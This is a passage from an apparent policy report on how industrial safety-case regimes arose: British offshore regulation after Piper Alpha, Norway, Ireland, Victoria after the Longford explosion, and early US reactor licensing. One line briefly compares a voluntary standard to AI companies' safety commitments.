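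Five months after the disaster, the energy minister Peter Morrison told MPs that the current regime "closely reflects" the one the Burgoyne committee had recommended (Hansard (1988)). Dobson said in 1990 that, according to Cullen's findings, virtually nothing had been done about the committee's recommendations. The two men seem to have had different recommendations in mind. The Department had become the lead agency, as the committee's majority wished, but Burgoyne had also wanted regulations that set goals and left companies to choose the means, and that change came only after Cullen's report.

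The union officials were right about where responsibility should go, but the inquiry did not confirm their reason. According to Wakeham, Cullen found no evidence that the Department had put production before safety, and did not base his recommendation on its lack of independence. A Glasgow professor was more critical in The Independent, writing in *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* that the oil majors had run the industry "virtually on their own terms".

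The Department's staff shortage is easier to document. Dobson said that in July 1988 it had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, apparently using a wider count and a later date. He also said the Department had struggled to recruit people whose skills the industry also wanted.

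### Norway, on the other side of the same sea

Norway put safety conditions in its first offshore licences in 1965, a year before anyone drilled there. In 1972 its parliament created the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate to oversee both safety and the oil. *50 Years of Safety*, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's (2022) history of the regime, shows how much the country then changed in response to fairly small accidents.

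On 1 November 1975 a riser, one of the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, caught fire on the Norwegian Ekofisk field. Three people died when a rescue capsule fell while the crew was lowering it. The government ordered the operator, Phillips Petroleum, to let workers elect safety delegates. Within two weeks it also appointed a commission, which supported extending the country's new Working Environment Act to the platforms. The Act applied to fixed platforms from July 1977 and gave workers a say in safety decisions. After a well on the Ekofisk Bravo platform blew out in April 1977, releasing oil into the sea but killing nobody, the government reviewed the whole safety regime.

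The Directorate also rejected Mobil and Statoil's plan for the Statfjord B platform in 1976 and told them to move the living quarters. Norwegians called its decision "the most expensive letter in Norwegian history".

In 1978 parliament decided that the Directorate would answer to the labour ministry on safety and to the industry ministry on oil. This kept the specialists in one organisation, which dealt with Gray's concern about scarce experts. It also put their safety work under a minister with no stake in production, which dealt with the union officials' concern about conflicts of interest. Two years later Britain rejected separating the two responsibilities, without trying this arrangement.

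Then in March 1980 Norway had its worst offshore disaster when the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating rig where offshore workers lived, capsized, killing 123 people. The rig was outside the part of the regime that Norway had done most to strengthen, because the 1977 Act did not cover floating rigs, which Norway treated as ships. The Petroleum Directorate did not take over responsibility for them until 1985.

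Norway went on to require concept safety evaluations for new platforms. Early in the design, before changes become expensive, the operator works out which accidents the platform might suffer and checks whether the main supports, a place of shelter and a way out would last long enough for people to leave. The evaluation resembles a safety case, but it concentrates on the design and covers daily operations in less detail.

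Norway's regime was reactive by the definitions used here, since this formal demonstration became a duty only after the Alexander Kielland capsized. People in the industry often tell its history that way too, and the offshore safety blog Bud's Offshore Energy describes the regime as evolving "following the Alexander Kielland tragedy". But Trude Meland, a researcher at the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, dates its foundations to between 1975 and 1982 and says that much "was under way or in place" before the capsize. By then, Norway had taken important steps after three deaths and an oil spill.

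Politics helps to explain this. Through the 1970s Norway was trying to bring an industry run largely by Americans under Norwegian ownership, management and labour law. A safety reform that gave workers more power suited that programme, so the Ekofisk fire could lead to a law that a similar accident in Britain might not have. Meland admits there has been little research on why the Act came in as it did.

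### What Cullen borrowed and what he added

In Chapter 17 of his report, Cullen examined the British onshore regulations and Norway's requirements for offshore operators. Mansfield, who was a risk assessor, writes that Cullen wanted the offshore safety case to be broadly similar to the onshore one.

Cullen then added analyses suited to a place that people cannot easily leave. Operators had to study:

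- the risk of fire;
- how well emergency systems would survive an accident;
- whether smoke or gas could get into the living quarters;
- how people would evacuate, escape and be rescued.

These fed into a quantified risk assessment, like the one HSE had made for Canvey Island. Cullen also wanted each installation to have a temporary safe refuge, where the crew could shelter while someone decided what to do, and numerical standards for its performance. The refuge serves much the same purpose as the shelter in Norway's evaluations.

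Cullen's biggest departure from the onshore rules was to recommend that HSE should have to accept a platform's safety case, which was not required for chemical sites. Barrell reports complaints about this difference. He replied that it made no sense to demand proof that risks were as low as reasonably practicable and then not say whether the proof was good enough. He also thought that offshore workers deserved more assurance because they were so isolated.

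The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations on the day it published them, 12 November 1990. In April 1991 responsibility for offshore safety moved to a new Offshore Safety Division in HSE. Its first head was Barrell, who had described the onshore rules and their problems in 1984 (Hansard (1991)), so the division began with direct experience of running a safety-case regime. The division started with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

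Companies and the Department had begun improving equipment without waiting for the inquiry. The Department made rules on emergency shutdown valves in 1989. Operators reassessed their pipelines and, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, spent more than £250 million fitting another 57 systems for shutting off gas and oil on the seabed.

### Half the time it took after Flixborough

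The regulations date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993. After 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate any installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). That deadline came seven years and almost five months after Piper Alpha, about half the time that existing chemical sites had after Flixborough.

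| Stage | Time since Flixborough | Time since Piper Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Experts publish a scheme | 2 years (1976) | 2 years 4 months (November 1990) |
| Regulations require safety cases | 10 years (1984) | 4 years 4 months (November 1992) |
| Deadline for existing sites | 14 years 7 months (January 1989) | 7 years 5 months (November 1995) |

The first stage took slightly longer after Piper Alpha because a judge had to hear the evidence. Nearly all the time saved was between the experts' report and the regulations, a stage that took eight years for chemical sites and two for platforms. HSE and its advisers had spent much of those eight years developing the safety case, which Cullen could then adopt. The last stage took about four years onshore and three offshore, even though HSE had to decide whether to accept the offshore cases as well as read them.

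Having a design ready probably explains much of why regulation came faster offshore than onshore, but not all of it. Piper Alpha killed six times as many people as Flixborough, and the public could unite behind the inquiry's 106 recommendations. HSE had to cover a couple of hundred installations offshore, compared with more than a thousand chemical sites onshore. The onshore rules also had to wait for the European directive. Even with these advantages, HSE needed years to hire specialists and assess the safety cases, and a finished design could not shorten that work.

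A safety case might have come too late for Piper Alpha even if ministers had applied the 1984 regulations offshore. On the onshore timetable, Occidental would have had until January 1989 to submit one, six months after the explosion. But it would have needed an emergency plan by April 1985. Cullen found that neither workers nor managers were properly prepared for a major emergency, so the plan might have saved lives if the company had trained people to use it.

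Wilkinson gives two examples of the new duty leading companies to find problems themselves, as the safety case is meant to do. One operator, expecting the regulations, built a separate structure for its living quarters and connected it to the main platforms by a 70-metre bridge, a distance based on a prediction of what would happen if a riser failed. Another discovered that a modified platform from the 1970s had long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

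For HSE's evaluation, researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. By the end of 1995 the industry would have spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance, near the bottom of HSE's forecast of £1.2 billion to £2 billion. HSE also found evidence of a substantial fall in risk, but it was judging its own regulations, and the figures came from a limited number of safety cases written by operators.

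Rules written after a disaster tend to suit the place where it happened. Drilling companies complained that the Piper Alpha rules responded to an explosion on a large production platform and had little to do with their rigs. Barrell partly agreed, at least about the refuge, because Cullen's analysis mainly concerned big, complex platforms.

### Borrowing the safety case without the disaster

Wilkinson writes that Australia considered whether Cullen's report applied to its own offshore industry and decided to require safety cases, although it had not had a comparable offshore disaster. The European Union passed an offshore safety directive in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, as Thompson and Taylor (2018) record in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* Member states that had offshore production but no comparable disaster were therefore adopting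 a regime developed in response to disasters elsewhere.

The United States, where the rig exploded, tightened its rules but did not adopt the safety case in the Gulf, and still had not when the University of Aberdeen's *Regulating and Managing Offshore Energy Health and Safety* (2024) appeared. Several other countries have adopted the safety case after accidents elsewhere.

Ireland passed an Act in 2010 that made its energy regulator, the Commission for Energy Regulation, responsible for the safety of oil and gas production. No Irish platform had exploded, but residents of County Mayo had objected for years to a high-pressure pipeline near their homes, part of the Corrib gas project. That dispute probably did more than any accident to put safety on the political agenda. Under the Act, a company needs a safety permit, and to get one it must satisfy the Commission with a safety case.

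The Commission hired consultants from GL Noble Denton, an engineering firm, to compare regimes around the world. In Offshore Engineer's *Progress after Piper*, written for the disaster's 25th anniversary in 2013, two of the firm's staff say that the Irish rules drew on British and Norwegian practice, among others. They also say the Commission was fortunate to have "the time and freedom" to study the alternatives, which it might not have had after a catastrophe. They were promoting their own work, but Britain did have less freedom to choose. HSE consulted widely on its draft and received over 100 responses, but it could not reopen the main choices because ministers had accepted all of Cullen's recommendations on the first day.

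The Commission could also write a single set of rules for onshore and offshore production. Britain had separate regimes because it had regulated each industry after that industry's own accidents. But without a crisis, there was little urgency. By 2013 the consultants had been advising the Commission for several years, and they still described the regulations as something it was working to introduce.

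## Longford: an Australian standard written before the explosion and made law after it

Australia adopted the safety case for its offshore platforms after Piper Alpha. In September 1996, a national body published a standard with much the same provisions for plants on land, but each state could decide whether to make it law. Victoria had not done so when a gas plant run by Esso, Exxon's Australian subsidiary, exploded at Longford on 25 September 1998.

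### Where the standard came from

The National Occupational Health and Safety Commission (NOHSC), which included governments, unions and employers, decided in mid-1991 to develop a standard. In the preface to the second edition, *Control of Major Hazard Facilities* (2002), NOHSC justified the work by citing recent Australian accidents. A chemical plant fire at Seven Hills in December 1989 and a large gas fire at St Peters in April 1990 were both in Sydney. The third accident was the Coode Island fire at a chemical storage terminal in Melbourne in August 1991, which probably came too late to explain the decision but may have helped to keep the work going. The preface does not mention Bhopal, which probably influenced the standard indirectly, through the foreign rules that the drafters used.

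According to NOHSC's *Major Hazard Facilities Annual Situation Report* (2003), an expert group drew on the European Community's rules and the work of HSE and the ILO to write the national standard, and took its threshold quantities from British and European lists. The group also used draft legislation from the governments of New South Wales and Victoria, so Victoria had been working on its own law before the national standard was finished. A library record of NOHSC's *Control of major hazard facilities* (1995) shows that NOHSC published a draft for discussion that year.

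Under the standard, a company had to notify the authorities if it held more than a tenth of the threshold quantity of a listed substance. If it held more than the full threshold, its site became a major hazard facility. The operator then had the usual duties of a major-hazard regime, such as the safety report and near-miss reporting, and had to review its risk assessment at least every five years.

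NOHSC expected the states to turn the standard into law but had no power to make them. On its own, the standard created no more legal duty than AI companies' voluntary safety commitments do.

Western Australia made the standard binding a year before Longford exploded. From September 1997, the state applied it through a 1961 explosives and dangerous goods law, making a safety report a condition of the licence that operators needed to store dangerous goods. NOHSC described this arrangement in a 2003 document, but wrote in the same document that no Australian jurisdiction had implemented the standard when Longford exploded. It may have left out Western Australia because the state had passed no new legislation.

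NOHSC attributed the slow progress elsewhere to practical problems. Several agencies shared responsibility for the same sites, which the main employers' association blamed for much of the delay. Most jurisdictions had few people able to analyse a complex plant, and Tasmania was short of people to draft the law. These explanations date from 2003 and may not explain Victoria's delay before 1998. Victoria already had a general workplace safety Act, which relied on companies to regulate themselves, and its ministers may have thought that was enough.

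### The explosion

At 8.19 on the morning of the accident, the pumps circulating warm oil through Longford's gas plant 1 stopped, and staff could not restart them. *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* (Clarke, 2000) describes what followed. Cold liquid kept flowing through the plant, and by 9.30 the temperature had fallen to −48°C, at which steel can become brittle. Staff later restarted the flow of warm oil, and the sudden heat broke open a heat exchanger. About ten tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped within a minute or two, and heaters 170 metres away ignited the cloud.

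The explosion and fire killed two employees and injured eight. Esso had not effectively isolated the site's other two gas plants from the first, so all three stopped, and Victoria had no other supplier. *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*, by Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, reports that customers lost gas for between 9 and 19 days. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* gives the number affected as 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, and the cost as about A$1.3 billion.

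Longford was a small accident by death toll, but this report counts it, like Seveso, as a disaster because of the damage it did. The government appointed a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of inquiry available. In *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, Hopkins (2003) attributes that decision to the economic cost. Andrew Hopkins, a social scientist at the Australian National University, was an expert witness at the inquiry and wrote the book *Lessons from Longford*, on which the 2003 paper draws.

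Esso had missed two chances to discover the danger. A month earlier, the warm oil had stopped flowing and ice had formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. Nobody entered this in the incident reporting system, which staff used for events that might injure a worker. Esso had carried out hazard and operability studies of the other two gas plants but had put off the study of gas plant 1 indefinitely because of the cost. Hopkins thinks the study would have identified the risk of losing the warm oil and of the metal turning brittle.

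### What the Royal Commission said about the missing law

The Royal Commission, led by the former High Court judge Sir Daryl Dawson, reported in June 1999. It found that the real causes were Esso's failures to train its operators for the loss of warm oil and to give them procedures for it. It treated the missing study as a contributing factor.

The Royal Commission also criticised the Victorian government for failing to pass legislation requiring a safety report from Esso, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. It thought that if the law had required a report before the accident, Esso would probably have identified "the very hazards which were in evidence on that day". It recommended a safety case regime for all of Victoria's major hazard facilities and a new authority to run it.

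Esso blamed its operators, and the government blamed Esso alone. The state's main union body blamed the regulatory system. Hopkins observes that each party picked the causes that suited its interests or that it had some power to change. The unions, for example, could put pressure on a government but could not reorganise Esso.

### Victoria's regulations of 2000

Victoria's new regulations took effect on 1 July 2000, 21 months after the explosion. Cooke and Sheers (2003), who both worked at the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe Victoria, describe in *Safety Case Implementation* how it put the regulations into practice. About 50 sites, ranging from oil refineries to privately owned warehouses, had to submit a safety case by 30 June 2002. WorkSafe then had six months to assess each case and decide whether to grant a licence of up to five years.

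The deadline fell three years and nine months after the explosion. Existing British platforms had about twice as long after Piper Alpha, and British chemical sites had about four times as long after Flixborough. Victoria had far fewer sites to deal with than Britain had onshore, and it did not have to wait for a directive. It could also base its regulations on the finished 1996 standard. The state left out the parts on land use and the environment, over which WorkSafe had no authority, and added duties to involve workers in preparing the safety case and to monitor how well the safety controls performed.

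All 42 sites still under the rules met the deadline. Some operators had cut their stocks to escape the rules, and one company that recovered arsenic from waste decided the business did not justify the expense of a safety case. WorkSafe extended about half of the assessments to a year, which required the government to amend the regulations. Much of the trouble was with warehouses, whose management systems were less formal. By mid-2003, according to NOHSC, the regulator had assessed 39 safety cases and issued 37 licences.

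Companies complained that they could not find out in advance what would earn a licence. WorkSafe replied that it could not define the standard before licensing began, and Cooke and Sheers suspect that this happens whenever a regulator runs such a system for the first time. WorkSafe also refused to approve parts of a case early, because it would later have to judge the whole. It did agree to examine a sample of each company's work before the deadline, and operators made immediate changes as a result.

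### Would an earlier law have prevented the explosion?

Hopkins argues that if Victoria had adopted the national recommendation, Esso would "almost certainly" have done its study of gas plant 1. Safety case rules already applied to the offshore fields that supplied the Longford plant and to the pipelines that carried its gas away, but the plant itself fell under the general workplace Act. Exxon had favoured such studies for all its existing plants since the early 1990s, but it left the decision to its subsidiaries, and Esso was under pressure to cut costs. A state can require a company to do such a study despite the cost, which neither Exxon's policy nor the national recommendation had done.

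The companies' experience after 2000 supports this. Cooke and Sheers report that compliance was lower than everyone had assumed, and that many firms with good safety records were surprised by the gaps in their own compliance. These firms had been free to follow the national standard since 1996.

There is also evidence against the argument. Voluntary policy had achieved something, since Esso had studied two of its three gas plants without any law requiring it. Its safety management system ran to about 140 manuals and documents, and the Royal Commission thought the system had become an end in itself. Kenney and colleagues put its incomplete implementation first among the lessons of Longford. A company like this could have written a safety case that looked complete and changed little on the plant, unless an inspector had noticed that the third plant had not been studied.

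Even if Victoria had made the standard binding when it was published in September 1996, with the two-year deadline it later used, Esso's safety case would not have been due until September 1998, the month of the explosion. Victoria actually took a year after the Royal Commission reported to write and consult on its regulations, and a similar delay would have pushed the deadline into 1999. Esso might still have studied gas plant 1 in time, because identifying hazards is early work in preparing a safety case. One could be more confident of this only if Victoria had passed its own draft law several years sooner.

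Hopkins admits that any claim about what would have happened otherwise is speculative. By the same reasoning, the explosion would probably not have happened if Esso had kept its engineers at Longford instead of withdrawing them in 1992, or if it had reported the icy pipes.

### The states that had no Longford

In 2001 every Australian government agreed to base its law on the 1996 standard, and all expected to have legislation by mid-2003. NOHSC recorded how much progress they had made by then.

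| Jurisdiction | Position in mid-2003 |
|---|---|
| Western Australia | Binding through licences since September 1997; specific regulations expected in 2004 |
| Victoria | Regulations in force since July 2000 |
| Queensland | Duties in force since May 2002; first safety reports due in March 2004 |
| New South Wales | Law expected in 2003–04 |
| Commonwealth (federal) sites | Advisory guidance since May 2000; regulations expected in 2004 |
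| South Australia | Law expected in mid-2004 |
| Tasmania | Law expected in late 2004 or early 2005 |
| Northern Territory | Reviewing its dangerous goods law; no date |
| Australian Capital Territory | No major hazard facilities; general dangerous substances law planned |

Some of these dates slipped badly. The federal government applied the standard to its own sites through regulations in 2007, eleven years after NOHSC declared it (Australian Government, 2007). In the Northern Territory, NT WorkSafe based its *Guide for Major Hazard Facilities* (2012) on guidance written to harmonise work safety laws across the country.

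New South Wales fits least well with the idea that an accident within a state leads it to pass a law. Two of the three fires that NOHSC cited in support of the standard had happened in Sydney, and the state had its own draft legislation by the mid-1990s, but it had still not made the standard law in 2003. Victoria also had a draft, as well as the Coode Island fire, but did not act until after Longford. Serious fires were evidently enough to get a standard written, but not enough to make either state adopt it as law.

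Each state regulates its own workplaces, so this comparison can treat each as a separate country. Victoria's regime is reactive. Western Australia's is borrowed, and the state adopted it before Longford, although none of the listed fires had happened there. Queensland borrowed its regime after Victoria's experience. It adopted most of the standard but exempted sites whose operators could show that an accident would pose no significant risk outside the site.

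Western Australia's regime was also weaker than Victoria's. Clarke noted that it did not require operators to show that risks to people on the site were as low as reasonably practicable. The regulator did not examine safety management systems in depth and relied on outside consultants, who either wrote the safety report or audited it. A state can make a standard binding quickly by attaching it to an existing licence, but the licensing office may not have the staff to check what companies submit.

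### What the explosion added

Before September 1998 Victoria had a published standard, its own draft law, and safety cases in use upstream and downstream of the plant. As NOHSC pointed out, the Royal Commission's recommendations overlapped substantially with the standard, so the inquiry did not have to discover what a good regime would require. The explosion prompted the decision to make the standard binding.

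The explosion also brought money and the will to enforce the rules. Hopkins said in an interview for IChemE's *The Long View on Longford* (2018) that Victoria funded its regime much better than other states because of the accident, which made the regime much more effective. WorkSafe had one safety case officer for every eight sites. Cooke and Sheers write that after Longford the government and the public were prepared to see a site lose its licence. They also think the delays in other states made Victoria's job easier, because a shortage of experts would have been crippling if every state had started at once.

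Australia's offshore regulator, set up in 2005, had less support. After a gas pipeline exploded at Varanus Island in Western Australia in 2008, *Offshore Petroleum Safety Regulation* (Bills and Agostini, 2009), an inquiry report to the federal government, endorsed the safety case, which had been compulsory offshore for years. But it found the regulator too hands-off and seriously short of resources, with audits that did not go deep enough. The regulator had about 55 staff, and Bills and Agostini thought it needed about 75.

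## Reactor licensing in the United States: a regime built before any reactor disaster

All the regimes described so far followed a disaster at home or borrowed from countries that had suffered one. Reactor licensing in the United States is the strongest candidate for an exception. The government appointed a committee on reactor hazards in 1947, had a standard written procedure by 1951, and began extending its controls to private companies under a 1954 Act.

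A reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction, usually to make heat. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and build up in the fuel. McCullough, Mills and Teller, who all sat on the government's safety committee, calculated in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors* (1955) that a reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat would still hold as much radioactivity a day after shutdown as about 300 tons of radium. They thought it misleading to compare a reactor with an atomic bomb, because a reactor cannot explode with nearly that force. The danger to the public is that fission products could escape and drift over a town.

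They described two main ways this could start. The chain reaction could run away, perhaps in less than a second, or the cooling could fail after the operators had shut the reactor down. Fission products keep giving off heat after shutdown, at first about 7 per cent of the reactor's normal power, and without cooling this heat can melt the fuel. No runaway reactor had yet killed anyone, which the three men attributed to luck.

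### Trials on paper

In 1946 Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to run the US nuclear programme. The AEC owned every reactor in the country when it set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947, so the committee was advising the AEC on its own reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the committee for six years.

American industry had progressed by trial and error, but Teller explained that this method was too dangerous for reactors. A mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people, and a mistake in an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a reactor accident could endanger a whole city. He therefore wrote that "the trials had to be on paper", in a passage quoted in *Controlling the Atom*, an official history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984).

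The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a plausible accident more serious than any the designers had discussed, and if they could, they considered the analysis inadequate.

The first engineer on the committee rejected this approach. He told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience and that there was too little experience to set any. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. He had a point, because experts who have never seen an accident may worry about the wrong one, but the committee wanted to avoid the serious accidents that would provide that experience.

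Its partial answer was to propose a remote site where engineers could make reactors malfunction on purpose. The AEC was sceptical but opened a testing station in Idaho in 1949, and in July 1954 engineers there deliberately destroyed a small reactor and melted part of its core. These tests were limited because a test reactor does not build up the fission products of one that has run for years.

Some of Teller's friends called his group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". It could only advise, and the AEC did not consult it on how to balance safety against the rest of the nuclear programme. But according to Mazuzan and Walker it was highly influential, and by 1951 the AEC had turned its questions into a required document, the hazards summary report. The designer had to describe:

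- the reactor, its safety mechanisms and the plan for operating it;
- every known hazardous feature, with the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind the assessment;
- how much radioactive material a failure might release, and the damage to be expected;
- the site's drainage, earthquakes and weather;
- the people living nearby, and any vital industries or defence installations within reach.

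*Hazards Summary Report for the Battelle Research Reactor*, by Chastain, Redmond and colleagues, is recognisably a safety case, written more than thirty years before Britain required one from chemical sites. It shows how thorough an applicant might be. Battelle, a research institute, wanted permission for a research reactor. Its report had sections on the radiation from a drifting cloud and on what rain would wash out of it, appendices on weather and earthquakes, and a "catastrophe plan".

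### The reactor on a college campus

North Carolina State College wanted to build a reactor for teaching and research, which would be the first outside the AEC's own programme. The AEC was keen to have it, but the site was a busy campus. According to *Part II*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over reactor safety, the Safeguard Committee asked the college for a hazards summary report covering what would happen if the chain reaction ran away, if fire, sabotage or an earthquake released radioactive material, or if the reactor leaked in ordinary use.

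The college chose a water boiler reactor, in which the chain reaction weakens sharply as the temperature rises. A runaway reaction would therefore tend to stop itself, and the designers believed the reactor was "student-proof". They added interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and surrounded the reactor with very dense concrete to discourage sabotage.

The college needed the AEC's decision before it committed money, but it did not yet have a complete design for the committee to examine. The AEC therefore approved the reactor in two stages. Once the college had dealt with the most important design questions, it could start building, and the AEC signed a contract to supply enriched uranium. The AEC kept the fuel until the college had answered every remaining question and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953.

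No law yet required a college to have a licence for a reactor, but the AEC could enforce its terms without such a law because the government owned all the enriched uranium and could refuse to deliver any. Clifford Beck, the physicist who had started the project, later joined the AEC and ran the branch that examined hazard reports.

### From distance to containment

At first the committee relied mainly on distance to protect the public. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor that the operator had to control. The radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts.

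For a small reactor producing 10 megawatts (10,000 kilowatts) of heat, the square root is 100, so the radius is one mile. A large power station that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, because most of the heat never becomes electricity. The square root of 3 million is about 1,730, so the radius is 17 miles. The table also includes two reactors from the 1950s: a test reactor that NASA planned near Sandusky, Ohio, and the Shippingport power station near Pittsburgh. The areas come from the formula.

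| Reactor | Heat output (megawatts) | Exclusion radius (miles) | Area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| NASA test reactor, Sandusky | 60 | 2.4 | 19 |
| Shippingport | 230 | 4.8 | 72 |
| Large power station | 3,000 | 17 | 940 |

The radius grows with the square root of the power, so the area grows in proportion to the power. A large power station would need an area nearly the size of Luxembourg.

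The formula assumed a reactor with no protective building, an accident that released half the reactor's fission products in a cloud, and some time for people to get away. Someone at the boundary would still receive 300 roentgens of radiation over the whole body, a dose that can kill. The land outside the boundary was a "hazard area" where people could live but where the committee wanted no large towns or important industries.

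Electricity companies wanted power stations close to their customers because transmission lines are expensive. Engineers offered containment, a sealed structure around the reactor, as a substitute for empty land. General Electric put a large steel shell around the submarine reactor it was designing at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. The designers of a research reactor near Chicago used a gas-tight concrete building, and Shippingport also had containment. Designers then provided it for every American power reactor except some gas-cooled ones and a few experiments in remote places.

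The Army planned a small power reactor close to Washington, and Alco Products' *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor* (1955) said that the reactor's nearness to the Capitol made containment "of the utmost importance". The Indian Point station, 24 miles from New York City, had a double containment.

Relying more on containment and less on distance made commercial nuclear power practical, but a steel shell protects people only if it survives the accident, whereas putting a reactor 17 miles away reduces the danger whatever goes wrong inside it. The committee still took distance into account. In 1957 it approved NASA's reactor, three miles from Sandusky, but said it would have preferred a less populated area.

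### Rules for an industry that did not yet exist

In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which ended the government's monopoly and let private companies own reactors. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, attributes the Act mainly to Cold War rivalry. Officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would build a civilian nuclear industry first, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. The few opinion polls on nuclear power found strong public support. Unlike the laws that followed Piper Alpha and Longford, the Act did not depend on public anger about a company or accident.

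The Act required anyone who wanted to run a reactor to get a licence and meet the AEC's safety standards. It also instructed the AEC to encourage the new industry. For reactors still in development, which included all the early power stations, the AEC was to impose only the minimum regulation consistent with public health and safety. The AEC was also still making nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress had considered a separate safety agency, but decided against it because there were too few experts for two organisations and the technology was so new. Britain gave similar reasons in 1980 for leaving offshore safety with its Department of Energy.

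Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners who ran the AEC, said in 1955 that "our great hazard" was unnecessary regulation that would kill the new industry at birth. But the AEC and the companies also knew that an accident could set the industry back for years.

The AEC's lawyers and engineers issued the main rules in 1955 and early 1956. They covered radiation limits, the handling of nuclear fuel and the qualifications of reactor operators. A company needed a construction permit and, once the plant was finished, an operating licence, much as at North Carolina State. The AEC judged each reactor individually because almost every design was different and a universal standard would soon have been out of date. McCullough, who had succeeded Teller as chairman of the committee, told Congress that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

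Few people reviewed reactor hazards. The committee's part-time members met 20 times between 1947 and 1953, then seven times in about a year after the spring of 1954. In 1955 the AEC created a full-time staff to examine hazards, which grew from two specialists to fourteen within a year.

### The Fermi reactor and the insurance problem

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs. Engineers had much less experience with this type than with reactors cooled by ordinary water. The safety committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC privately that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could operate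 there without danger to the public.

In June, while the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the reactor safeguards committee's doubts. The AEC refused to give the safeguards committee's report to the governor of Michigan. It offered the report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC for Congress, only on condition that it stay confidential, and the Joint Committee declined the offer.

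On 2 August the AEC granted the permit by three votes to one. It called the permit "conditional" because the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one without being satisfied on safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

Two-stage approval had worked for a small reactor at a college. At Lagoona Beach it let the AEC put off the hardest questions until the companies had spent heavily, when refusing a license would be much harder. The AEC later licensed the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt.

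The dispute gave Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, a reason to change the licensing process. He had his staff consider splitting the AEC in two, but they advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit. Instead he proposed to establish the advisory committee by law, make its reports on licence applications public, and require a public hearing on every application. The AEC opposed all three changes, but Anderson attached them to a separate bill that the agency badly wanted.

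That law was about insurance. Electricity companies and manufacturers feared that one accident could cost more than they owned. A group of insurance executives studied the AEC's records at its invitation and reported in 1955 that the potential for catastrophe was remote but "more serious than anything" then known in industry. They also wanted licensing to remain conditional on strict standards and on the safety committee or one like it. Insurers eventually formed pools that could offer about $60 million per reactor, when no other American industry had ever obtained more than $15 million.

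In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of how bad a reactor accident could be. It considered an accident in which a large reactor near a city released fission products with no containment to stop them. In the worst case thousands of people would die and property damage would run to billions of dollars, though the experts thought such an accident extremely unlikely.

That year General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on the Dresden power station, then under construction in Illinois, unless the government provided cover. In August Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover for each accident. Walker describes the figure as rather arbitrary. Anderson wanted a limit so that the government's commitment to the industry would not be open-ended, and the AEC had at first opposed one because nobody could estimate the damage reliably.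 The Act limited companies' liability to a total of $560 million, far below the losses in WASH-740's worst case.

A hypothetical accident therefore led Congress to pass a statute, mostly to help the industry, and Anderson used the industry's need for it to obtain a stronger regulator. The bargain also gave companies less financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, because they knew they would never pay for most of the harm, so safety depended more on the licensing system.

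### The maximum credible accident

Regulators still had to decide which accident a reactor should be able to withstand. If they assumed the worst conceivable one, reactors would have to be hundreds of miles from a city, but if they assumed that every safety device would work, any site would do. They chose an accident between these extremes, which became known as the maximum credible accident. They defined it as the single equipment failure or operating error that would cause the most dangerous release of fission products.

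For a reactor cooled by ordinary water, regulators decided that the worst credible accident was the complete break of a large cooling pipe. The water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and fission products would escape into the containment building. The regulators assumed that the building would hold and leak only 0.1 per cent of its contents a day.

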